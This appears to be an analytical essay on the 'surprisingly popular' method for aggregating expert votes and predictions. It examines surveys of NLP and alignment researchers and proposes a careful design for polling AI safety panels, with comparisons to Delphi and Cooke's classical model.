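| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war | 36% | 37% | Disagree | Disagree |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% | Agree | Agree |
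| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% | Agree | Agree |
| The field should draw more on other sciences | 82% | 53% | Agree | Agree |
| Most research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% | Tie | Agree |
| Most research on open-ended text generation is on the wrong track | 41% | 37% | Disagree | Agree |
| Most research on interpreting black-box models is on the wrong track | 42% | 35% | Disagree | Agree |
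| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 41% | 35% | Disagree | Agree |

(Inductive biases are assumptions built into a model that steer what it learns.)

Across all 32 statements, the rule and the majority give the same answer 26 times and different answers three times. The vote was tied on two other statements, and the rule gives no answer on the remaining one because the vote share equalled the predicted share. The table uses the percentages in the paper's charts, a few of which differ from those in its text. For example, the chart gives 86% for industry's citations, but the text gives 82%. None of these differences changes an answer.

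### The three overruled majorities

In all three cases, most respondents disagreed with the statement, but the rule selects "agree". According to the rule, most research on text generation and on black-box interpretability is on the wrong track, and governments should regulate NLP systems.

Nobody can look up whether these verdicts are right. One respondent asked whether "on the wrong track" meant asking the wrong question or finding the wrong solution. Whether governments should regulate something depends on values as well as facts. Other respondents said their answer depended on whether the statement meant developing a system or releasing it. So the survey can't show whether the rule improved on the majority, because the two never disagreed on a question with a checkable answer.

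The verdict on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, would matter most to AI safety, which relies heavily on it. The 7-point gap there is probably too large to be chance, since chance typically moves a vote share by about 3 points in a survey of this size. The 4-point gap on text generation could easily be chance.

A more general reason to doubt all three is that people may tend to agree with whatever statement a survey puts in front of them, without expecting the same of their colleagues. Of the 31 statements with any gap, the rule selects "agree" for 24. Averaged over all the statements, 57% of respondents agreed, but they predicted only 51%. Showing some respondents a negated version of each statement would have helped test this. Michael and colleagues considered doing so but decided that it would complicate the analysis.

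If this tendency added 7 points to the gap on every statement, subtracting them would reduce the interpretability gap to about zero and make the other two negative. The rule would then overrule five other majorities instead of these three, including the 58% who said that AGI should be a priority. Which majorities the rule overrules may therefore depend on whether the statements happened to be worded with "should" or "should not".

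The votes may also be partly reactions to what respondents predicted their colleagues would say. Michael and colleagues suggest that people sometimes answered to show where they stood relative to the field's received wisdom. Many of the statements could prompt this, because they are about whether the field does too much or too little of something. For example, a researcher with no strong opinion about scaling (building ever larger models) might think her colleagues are obsessed with it, so she agrees that the field focuses too much on scale and predicts that few others will. If most of her colleagues do the same, "agree" will be surprisingly popular. The proof of the rule assumes that the gap between votes and predictions comes from private evidence about the question, but in this example it comes entirely from a mistaken belief about other people.

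### Why large misjudgements support the majority

On 19 of the 32 statements, respondents' average prediction of how their peers would vote was off by at least 10 percentage points. The largest error was on whether scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field. Only 17% thought so, but the average prediction was 47%. The error was almost as large for support for drawing on other sciences, which was 82%. Only 11% of respondents predicted that it would be above 80%.

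Despite errors like these, the rule selects the majority answer for every statement that had one, which was 17 of the 19. The vote on the other two was tied.

Most of this follows from the rule's arithmetic. The rule overrules a majority only if respondents know which answer is ahead and overestimate its lead. If they wrongly believe the minority answer is ahead, they predict that the majority answer will get less than 50% of the vote. It actually gets more than 50%, so it is always surprisingly popular, whether or not it is true.

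Respondents were wrong about which side was ahead on five statements. For example, 67% agreed that most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value, but the average prediction was 48%. This is pluralistic ignorance, but it can't lead the rule to reject a mistaken majority, however severe it is.

The surprisingly popular method can overrule a large majority only if respondents predict an even larger one, but these respondents made cautious predictions. Their predictions were on average 9 percentage points away from an even split, compared with 17 for the votes. When one statement got 10 points more agreement than another, its average prediction was typically only about 4 points higher. Michael and colleagues suggest this caution may arise because social media makes issues look more controversial than they are, or because people guess closer to 50% when they are unsure.

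A straight line through the 32 pairs of votes and predictions implies that "agree" becomes surprisingly popular once about 45% of respondents agree. For this panel, the rule therefore worked roughly like a majority vote with a 45% threshold instead of 50%. For the art professionals in the 2017 experiments, the threshold was about 25%.

Giving more weight to confident predictions wouldn't have helped. In a 2022 version of the paper, Michael and colleagues report that the 5% of people who were "completely confident" in their predictions had the largest average error, 20.9 points. People who were only "slightly confident" had the smallest, 18.5 points.

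The survey also had one question with more than two answers, about where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from. The most popular answer, chosen by 33%, was better formulation of problems and design of tasks. Only 12% ranked it first when asked to order the answers by expected popularity, so the leading answer again did better than expected. Although only 3% chose "other", 20% ranked it as the most popular answer. Michael and colleagues concluded that these respondents had probably filled in the ranking backwards, and reversed their rankings.

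### Predictions that were almost right

The average prediction was within two points of the vote on seven statements. These seven include three of the four statements about AGI and major risks, which are the closest to AI safety. The three are that AGI should be a priority, that recent models are steps towards it, and that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war.

The surprisingly popular method relies on the gap between an answer's actual and predicted support, so accurate predictions leave it with almost no basis for choosing an answer. In the ideal model, a tiny gap means that the panel is either nearly sure of the truth or knows very little. A panel that splits 58 to 42 can't be nearly sure, so if the model applies at all, the split on whether AGI should be a priority contains almost no information about the right answer.

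With gaps this small, chance may decide the result. On the catastrophe statement, the vote share for "agree" was 36% and the predicted share was 37%, so the rule selects "disagree". It would have selected "agree" if a few of the 327 respondents had changed sides.

Scoring each prediction band at its midpoint could also have changed the result for this statement. If a third of respondents chose 20–40% but meant about 25%, scoring them at 30% would have raised the average prediction by 1.7 points, enough to turn "agree" into "disagree".

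Bands can produce absurd results even when predictions are perfect. If all respondents had known that exactly 86% would agree about industry's citations, they would all have chosen 80–100%. Scoring that band at its midpoint would have made their average prediction 90%, and because the actual 86% was lower, the rule would have overruled the majority.

People also interpreted the catastrophe question differently. Some said that AI would never get to press the "big red button". Others thought that a mistake by a minor AI warning system could start a war if tensions were already high. Some said that "all-out nuclear war" was too strong and that they would have agreed with a milder wording. "Plausible" could mean anything from possible to likely. A respondent predicting the vote had to guess how colleagues would read the question as well as what they believed.

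An unrepresentative sample can also change the result when gaps are small. Among respondents in the United States, 61% agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, compared with 31% in Europe. US residents made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body. If they had made up 35% of respondents, and each group had voted as it did, overall agreement would have fallen from 51% to about 46%. That would have reversed the majority answer and, if the average prediction had stayed at 49%, the surprisingly popular answer too.

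Michael and colleagues chose not to adjust their results in this way because they had few respondents from some regions, and giving those people more weight would mostly have amplified noise.

Large gaps between the vote and the average prediction depend less on who responded. For instance, 82% of academics but only 58% of industry researchers agreed that private firms have too much influence on the field, and the average prediction was 61%. Industry researchers would have to make up about seven eighths of the sample for the vote to fall to 61%.

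### What has happened since 2022

About a third of the statements are forecasts, and none has reached its deadline. The forecasts about industry's citations and about a collapse in funding and jobs both run until 2032, although spending on language models has grown enormously so far. The statements about scaling, automation and catastrophe cover the whole century.

The question with the clearest provisional answer is whether the large models of 2022 were significant steps towards AGI. The 57% who agreed look right, because AI has since built on those models and advanced much faster than most forecasters expected. Some people will always dispute this, because the survey deliberately left AGI undefined. The surprisingly popular rule favours neither answer, because the average prediction was also 57%.

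The rule may have done worse on two other statements. It selects "agree" for the claims that solving some important problems will require explicit linguistic structure and that solving some will require inductive biases designed by experts. Progress since 2022 has come mainly from general-purpose neural networks that have neither. Both answers could still turn out to be right, because a single important problem that general methods never solve would be enough.

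In response to a related statement, 61% agreed that linguistics or cognitive science will clearly inspire at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030. Samuel Bowman, one of the survey's authors, called this "very optimistic" in *Survey of NLP Researchers*, since the claim was clearly false of the most-cited systems at the time. The surprisingly popular rule selects "agree" because agreement was 19 points higher than respondents predicted.

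Rapid progress alone doesn't show that the 83% who rejected the scaling statement were wrong, because the claim they rejected was that existing techniques would be enough. Michael and colleagues noted in 2023 that the best models already used new techniques as well as more data. One was Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a set of written principles.

Even after all the deadlines have passed, these forecasts will provide little evidence on whether the rule beats a majority vote, because the two gave the same answer on every forecast that had a majority.

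### What alignment researchers thought their peers believed

NLP researchers are not AI safety researchers, and only a few of the statements concerned safety. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes a smaller survey of about 125 researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop all work at AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research.

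Respondents rated their agreement with statements of the form "I think X" on a five-point scale. They then used the same scale for "I think the alignment community as a whole believes X". Berg and colleagues wanted to look for something like the false-consensus effect, and they found several clear misjudgements:

- Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought that the community did.
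- Most rejected the idea that advancing AI's capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals, but they thought that the community accepted it.
- More than 55% thought that alignment should be a more multidisciplinary field, but they expected a lukewarm response from others.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that alignment researchers were more optimistic about making significant progress before AGI arrives than they expected one another to be.

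Comparing the two sets of ratings does not reliably identify the surprisingly popular answers, because a rating of what the community believes is not a prediction of how many people hold each view. Suppose 40 of 100 researchers expect AGI within five years, and everyone predicts that 45 do. "No" is surprisingly popular, because 60% give that answer and only 55% were predicted to. But if asked whether the community as a whole expects AGI within five years, all 100 would say no, because they all think that fewer than half of researchers do. Comparing the 40% who expect AGI with the 0% who attribute that view to the community would then make "yes" wrongly appear surprisingly popular.

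The ratings are also ambiguous. "Somewhat agree" could mean that a small majority of the community believes something, that most members believe it weakly, or that the respondent isn't sure what the community believes. Some respondents may have thought mainly of the community's best-known members. AE Studio recognised part of the problem and suggested that a future version could ask respondents to predict the full distribution of answers.

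For the AGI question, the rule would probably select "no". Suppose 35% of respondents expected AGI within five years and 60% said that the community did. If those 60% had in mind an average vote share of 65%, and the rest 35%, the predicted share would be 53%. It could fall below 35% only if the 60% had barely more than half the community in mind and the rest expected almost nobody to agree.

As in the NLP survey, that is also the majority's answer, because the researchers were wrong about which side was ahead. The rule always picks the majority's answer when that happens. Nobody can score this question until spring 2029. If AGI arrives before then, the majority and the rule will both have been wrong, and the answer that researchers mistakenly expected most of their colleagues to give will have been right.

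The gap between predicted and actual answers to the capabilities question could have several explanations. Berg and colleagues suggest that alignment researchers think capabilities are advancing so fast that their own work is unlikely to add much, but don't realise that their colleagues think so too. Under the rule, the gap would count as evidence that the two goals are compatible. But it could also arise because people who see a conflict argue about it more in public, or because respondents read the question differently. Two respondents told AE Studio that the wording was unclear.

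AE Studio found a similar error in a separate survey of about 250 people active in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Respondents rated how promising work on AI risk was on a five-point scale. Their ratings averaged 3.84, but they predicted an average of 4.43. The predictions were closer to the priorities of the movement's major funders than to its members' opinions. People may judge a community's beliefs partly by where its money goes, which is a poor guide if a few donors provide most of the money.

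### When researchers know each other's priorities

Alignment researchers did much better at predicting which research directions their colleagues found promising. They correctly expected the most enthusiasm for interpretability and for evaluations, which test what AI models can do and how they behave. They also correctly expected less enthusiasm for getting AI to solve alignment, and the least for theoretical work.

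Researchers can see which topics their colleagues write about and which ones attract new people, so it isn't surprising that they got this right. But being able to tell what is popular doesn't mean they can tell what will work. Respondents generally did not think that current research, including the kinds they liked best, was on track to solve alignment before AGI.

Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability are popular partly because they offer quick, measurable and prestigious results. If so, a vote on which direction is most promising would overrate them. The surprisingly popular rule could correct this only if researchers predicted even more enthusiasm than there was. They predicted about the right amount, so the gap between predicted and actual enthusiasm would be close to zero. In a group of 125, chance typically moves a vote near 50% by about 4.5 points either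 way, so the rule's answer would be little better than random.

The result is also in tension with the 2022 NLP survey, where the rule supported the claim that most research on interpreting black-box models was on the wrong track. Two years later, alignment researchers counted interpretability among the most promising directions. Neither result refutes the other, because the two groups answered different questions and interpretability research changed a lot in between. But someone who had used the rule to choose a research direction in 2022 would have avoided the work that many safety researchers now value most.

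It is unclear how well the 125 respondents represent the field. AE Studio recruited nearly all of them through a post on the forum LessWrong and promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible researcher. The donations came to $3,720, enough for 93 people. Of these, 37 chose AI Safety Camp, a training programme, to receive the donation, so people connected with it may have been overrepresented.

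One reader who quit the survey partway through argued that such a long questionnaire from a little-known company would attract mostly junior people. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment sample had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. 18% also said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. The sample was therefore more experienced than the critic feared, though most respondents in it were under 30.

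AE Studio published the anonymised answers and its analysis code in the *alignment survey dashboard*, so other researchers can compare the full distributions of ratings. They can't convert those ratings into predicted shares, however, because AE Studio didn't ask respondents for percentages.

### Predictions from outside the panel

Some organisers have collected predictions from people who weren't on the panel. In 2021, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* reported the views of 44 of the roughly 117 people invited (about 38%) on how likely AI was to make the future drastically worse than it could have been. A separate post let readers make their own predictions before they saw the results. For its *Metasurvey*, AI Impacts invited readers of its blog to guess the results of an expert survey that was still under way.

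Predictions from outsiders may still be useful for the surprisingly popular rule, because the proof doesn't require the people who predict to vote. The predictions could come from an outsider with no private evidence, who would have less reason to distort them to help one side win.

Outsiders have to know how the experts would vote in each case. Readers of a blog about AI risk may know what prominent researchers have said in public, but quieter researchers' votes are harder to predict. If readers overestimate how worried the experts are, the reassuring answer will be surprisingly popular, even if the experts have no private evidence for it.

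Both surveys also asked mainly for probabilities, so an organiser would need to turn them into yes-or-no answers with a cutoff, or use one of the methods for numerical estimates. The organiser of the 2021 survey warned against drawing strong conclusions from its numbers, because people's views may have affected whether they replied, and many added caveats that an average leaves out. With only 44 replies, a handful of missing pessimists or optimists could easily shift the results by more than any gap between the answers and the predictions.

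More recently, in *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, the research group CaML put a series of disputed claims to a panel of 15 alignment researchers and then to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. CaML wants to compare the two groups' answers. It asks people how much credence they give each claim, but not what they expect others to say. One reader complained that his answers could range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" depending on how he defined the terms.

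CaML says it ran the polls partly because people have "very different intuitions about where the alignment community stands". Asking respondents to predict how others would answer each claim would have recorded those intuitions. But the votes would still have provided little information for the surprisingly popular method, because in a panel of 15, chance typically moves a vote near 50% by about 13 points.

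## How a panel of AI safety researchers could be asked

The surprisingly popular method can only find a right answer if one exists, so an organiser who wants to try it on AI safety should start by choosing the questions. What counts as right depends on the kind of question.

| Kind of question | Example | The right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A fact people will learn later | Will an AI company report before 2029 that one of its models copied itself to outside computers without permission? | Whatever happens |
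| A fact people may never learn | If a company had released a certain model without safeguards, would someone have used it in a deadly attack? | What would have happened, although nobody can observe it |
| A judgement about current evidence | Given current evidence, is it more likely than not that a certain test detects models that hide dangerous abilities? | The answer the evidence best supports, even if it later proves false |
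| A question of values | Should society accept slower medical progress in return for a lower risk of catastrophe? | None that the rule can find, since people can agree on all the facts and still disagree |

An organiser can make a vague question checkable by naming a judge. The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in its 2022 tournament whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. In 2026 the institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, and expected it in 2050 if it happened at all. Both questions will have clear answers, but only about what Bostrom or the panel believes.

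The method is most useful for facts that nobody can check. Prelec and colleagues note that prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events, can't settle a bet on what would have happened under a different policy, but their method can still give an answer. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, give the toxicity of a new substance in humans as an ideal subject for expert judgement, because it is measurable in theory but not in practice. The panel must still have some relevant expertise, and Colson and Cooke warn that nobody may have predictive expertise when an outcome depends heavily on how people behave. Safety researchers may know whether a test works, but they probably have no special insight into whether governments would have agreed to a pause.

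The rule best suits judgements about current evidence, because it is proven only to find the answer that the panel's evidence supports. The organiser would need to add a date to Prelec's phrase "given current evidence" and state whether members may use confidential knowledge. Without that statement, a researcher who has seen an unpublished failure might ignore it when voting, and the rule would miss the kind of evidence it is meant to find. For unlikely disasters, the organiser would also need a lower cutoff than "more likely than not", such as 5%.

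Many questions in AI safety mix facts with values. In one round of its polls, CaML asked researchers and forum readers whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. People who agreed seemed to compare the attention it gets with the moral stakes, while people who disagreed compared it with ordinary opinion. An organiser could separate the factual question of how many researchers work on the subject from the value question of how many should. In their survey of AI risks, Saeri and colleagues similarly consider disagreement about who is exposed to a risk largely factual, but disagreement about who should be responsible for it largely a matter of values.

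### The survey, step by step

Nobody seems to have tried the full procedure below on AI safety researchers. Most of its steps are meant to avoid problems that arose in other surveys.

1. Try out the wording first. Saeri and colleagues had six experts think aloud while using a draft scale of harm. During piloting, they raised the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year.
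2. Name the exact group whose answers members will predict. Prelec and colleagues told their art respondents that "professionals" meant people working with art in galleries or museums, and asked for separate predictions about professionals and students. "AI safety researchers" is much vaguer. One reader objected that about half of CaML's 14 panellists worked mainly on animals, digital minds or extreme suffering, which is not typical of the field. "The 20 members of this panel", with a list of their employers, leaves less to guess.
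3. Offer "yes", "no" and "don't know", then ask what percentage of those who choose a side will say yes. CaML's scale had a neutral midpoint, so it couldn't separate people with a balanced view from people who had no idea.
4. Collect the vote and the prediction before any discussion. Members who have heard their colleagues' opinions are partly reporting the result instead of predicting it.
5. Keep the answers anonymous, ideally by having an outside body collect them and remove the names.
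6. Include questions with known answers from the same field. Colson and Cooke advise against general knowledge questions, because experts do no better on them than other people. They suggest unpublished data or reports that are about to appear.
7. Report the vote share, the predicted share and the gap, with an interval that allows for correlation between members. Then repeat the calculation without each group in turn.
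8. Decide in advance when the result will be "no verdict", for example if the interval includes zero or if leaving out one group changes the answer.

Tests of AI models are a good source for step 6, because new scores appear every few months. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares one set of forecasts with the results. The median forecast was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two others, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. A dozen questions about such scores can show whether a panel's errors all lean the same way, which the organiser would want to know before trusting any method of combining its answers. They are too few to show whether the rule beats a majority vote.

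The organiser can check the popularity predictions for every question as soon as voting ends, and can reward the most accurate ones with a simple scoring rule.

### An invented panel

Suppose 20 researchers, five from each of four organisations, answer the question about the test for hidden abilities. All the numbers here are invented.

| Organisation | "Yes" votes | Average prediction of the "yes" vote |
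|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 73% |
| B | 4 of 5 | 73% |
| C | 3 of 5 | 73% |
| D | 0 of 5 | 61% |
| Whole panel | 12 of 20 (60%) | 70% |
| Panel without D | 12 of 15 (80%) | 73% |

"Yes" wins the vote but falls 10 points short of its predicted share, so the surprisingly popular answer is "no", meaning the test can't be relied on. This result depends on whether the organiser invited D. Without D, "yes" gets 80% against a predicted 73%, and the rule selects "yes". Leaving out A, B or C instead still gives "no", because "yes" then gets between 47% and 60% against a predicted 69%.

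The calculation without D is also open to dispute, because members of A, B and C were predicting the votes of all 20 people. Their prediction of 73% amounts to 14.6 "yes" votes. If they expected only one of those from D, they must have expected 13.6 from the other 15 people, which is 91%. The actual 80% is below that, so "no" would win with or without D. Asking members to predict each organisation's vote separately would remove this ambiguity but add three more questions.

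The interval also supports "no verdict". If all 20 people had voted independently, the interval for the "yes" gap, counting only chance in the votes, would run from about −31 to +11 points. But colleagues here vote alike, so the effective panel size is only about five. Treating the four organisations as the independent units gives an interval from −70 to +50 points.

### Informed, or merely different?

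D may still be right. Its members might have run an unpublished experiment in which a model fooled the test, or they might all have trained under one supervisor who never trusted such tests, and the votes could be identical in both cases.

The predictions are a weak clue to who has the best evidence. D predicted that 61% would vote "yes", almost exactly the real figure, and in the ideal model the people with the best evidence also predict best. But a group that often loses votes may have learned how much it usually loses by.

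The organiser could learn more by asking members for their reasons. Each member could give their main piece of evidence and say whether they think most of the panel knows about it. The organiser could then circulate the replies without names and hold a second vote. If people at A, B and C change their minds after reading about the experiment, D had information that they lacked. If they already knew about the experiment and thought it was badly designed, the panel disagrees about how to interpret shared evidence, and the gap is not a sign of hidden knowledge.

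If the three "no" voters at B and C cite the same flaw and have never worked with D, a shared supervisor is a less likely explanation. It would also help to know whether D did better than the others on known-answer questions about similar tests, and how its members voted on other subjects. If all five vote against every safety method, they probably share a general outlook, whatever they know about this one.

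Even with this material, it can be hard to judge who is better informed. In Field's survey, safety researchers knew more about AI safety theory than other respondents but were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts. Asking colleagues to rate one another is unlikely to settle the question, because Colson and Cooke cite a review of six expert panels in which such ratings matched people's experience and publication records but not their accuracy.

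### Discussion in rounds

The second vote in this example comes from the Delphi method, which needs at least two rounds and members willing to come back. Delphi can correct misunderstandings of the question and spread evidence that only some members have, and its anonymity reduces pressure to defer to famous colleagues.

Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds of ratings between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. After each of the first two rounds, the experts saw histograms of the ratings and one another's anonymous reasons. The researchers counted a rating as a consensus only if at least 90% of answers on a five-point scale were within one point of the median and more than 60% were equal to it. When experts rated how vulnerable different groups were to each risk, 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings met this standard, but only 14% of the "moderately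 vulnerable" ones did.

The experts still disagreed sharply about how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues write that Delphi "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements. That may be a good thing, because agreement in the last round can come from people seeing a histogram and moving towards the middle without having learned anything. More rounds also won't correct a false belief that the whole panel shares.

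Some organisers don't aim for agreement. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts saw the hardest hacking task that an imaginary AI model could solve, then estimated the chance that a criminal group with access to the model would succeed in developing and deploying malware. The study followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts use the discussion to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and the organisers mathematically combine any estimates that still differ.

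The surprisingly popular method would fit easily into a study like this. Before the discussion, members would vote and predict how the panel will vote. They would vote again afterwards. Only the first predictions would be usable, because a panel that has seen its own results will predict them almost perfectly, leaving almost no gap between predicted and actual votes.

Discussion takes a lot of expert time. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, had nine experts estimate twice, with a discussion in between, for only one of their nine attack scenarios. They also tried simulating experts with language models, an approach *Scalable Delphi* (2026) also explores. The models' probabilities were close to the humans', but they often gave lower estimates of how much AI would increase quantities such as the number of attackers,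 and their estimates were less uncertain. Simulated experts save expert time, but they have no unpublished experiments to report, so they can't replace an informed minority.

### Giving more weight to better records

Roger Cooke's method, often called the classical model, addresses overconfidence and differences in skill by weighting experts according to how well they answer questions with known answers. For each quantity, experts give a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value. On ten questions, a well-calibrated expert should miss about one, and has a 7% chance of missing three or more and a 0.2% chance of missing five or more. The method bases each expert's accuracy score on a similar calculation and multiplies it by a score for how narrow the ranges are. Experts whose accuracy score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

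The method can give most of a panel no weight. In one study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, nine experts answered 13 questions with known answers, and only two of the experts received any weight.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, reviewed 49 studies with 516 experts, only 133 of whom passed a standard test of accuracy. They compared equal weighting with Cooke's method, which weights experts by how well they answer questions with known answers. They set the weights using about 80% of each study's known-answer questions and tested both methods on the rest. Cooke's weights scored better in 42 of the 49 studies. The advantage came from narrower ranges, and equal weights were slightly better calibrated on the test questions. Cooke invented the method being tested, and Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior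 Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, cite other studies in which equal weights did about as well or only slightly worse.

For AI safety, the method seems most promising for near-term quantities, such as how much a new model will help hackers, because organisers can find closely related questions with known answers. It is much harder to justify for extinction risk, because participants' short-term accuracy in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, still lists validation among the field's unsolved problems.

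The weights also can't correct a panel whose members are all wrong. In about a fifth of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, no expert passed the accuracy test. The organiser would at least discover this problem from the test, but not from a vote with predictions.

### Tournaments and full distributions

A forecasting tournament also builds track records, but over months or years and with many more questions. It discourages careless answers and unfounded confidence because participants know they will be scored. It needs questions that resolve soon enough to be useful and participants who are willing to spend the time.

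Participants in the 2022 tournament were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public, whose typical member would have ranked around the third percentile among the participants. But individual participants did not beat a formula that assumed nothing would change. The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030.

An organiser who doesn't trust any of these methods to produce a verdict can publish the full distribution of answers with the reasons behind them. This takes little effort and doesn't correct mistakes, but it shows disagreement that a single number could hide. Murray and colleagues argue that detailed figures let experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree". Averages can also hide change. LEAP experts' average rating of AI's effect on society by 2040 rose only slightly, while the share who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century"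 rose from 38% to 53% in nine months.

For the invented panel, a reader would learn more from the four organisations' votes and D's description of its experiment than from "no" or "no verdict". But reporting that none of D's five members voted "yes" would reveal how each of them voted to their employer and everyone else. The organiser would have to get permission from all five, or leave out the organisations' names and perhaps some details of the experiment.
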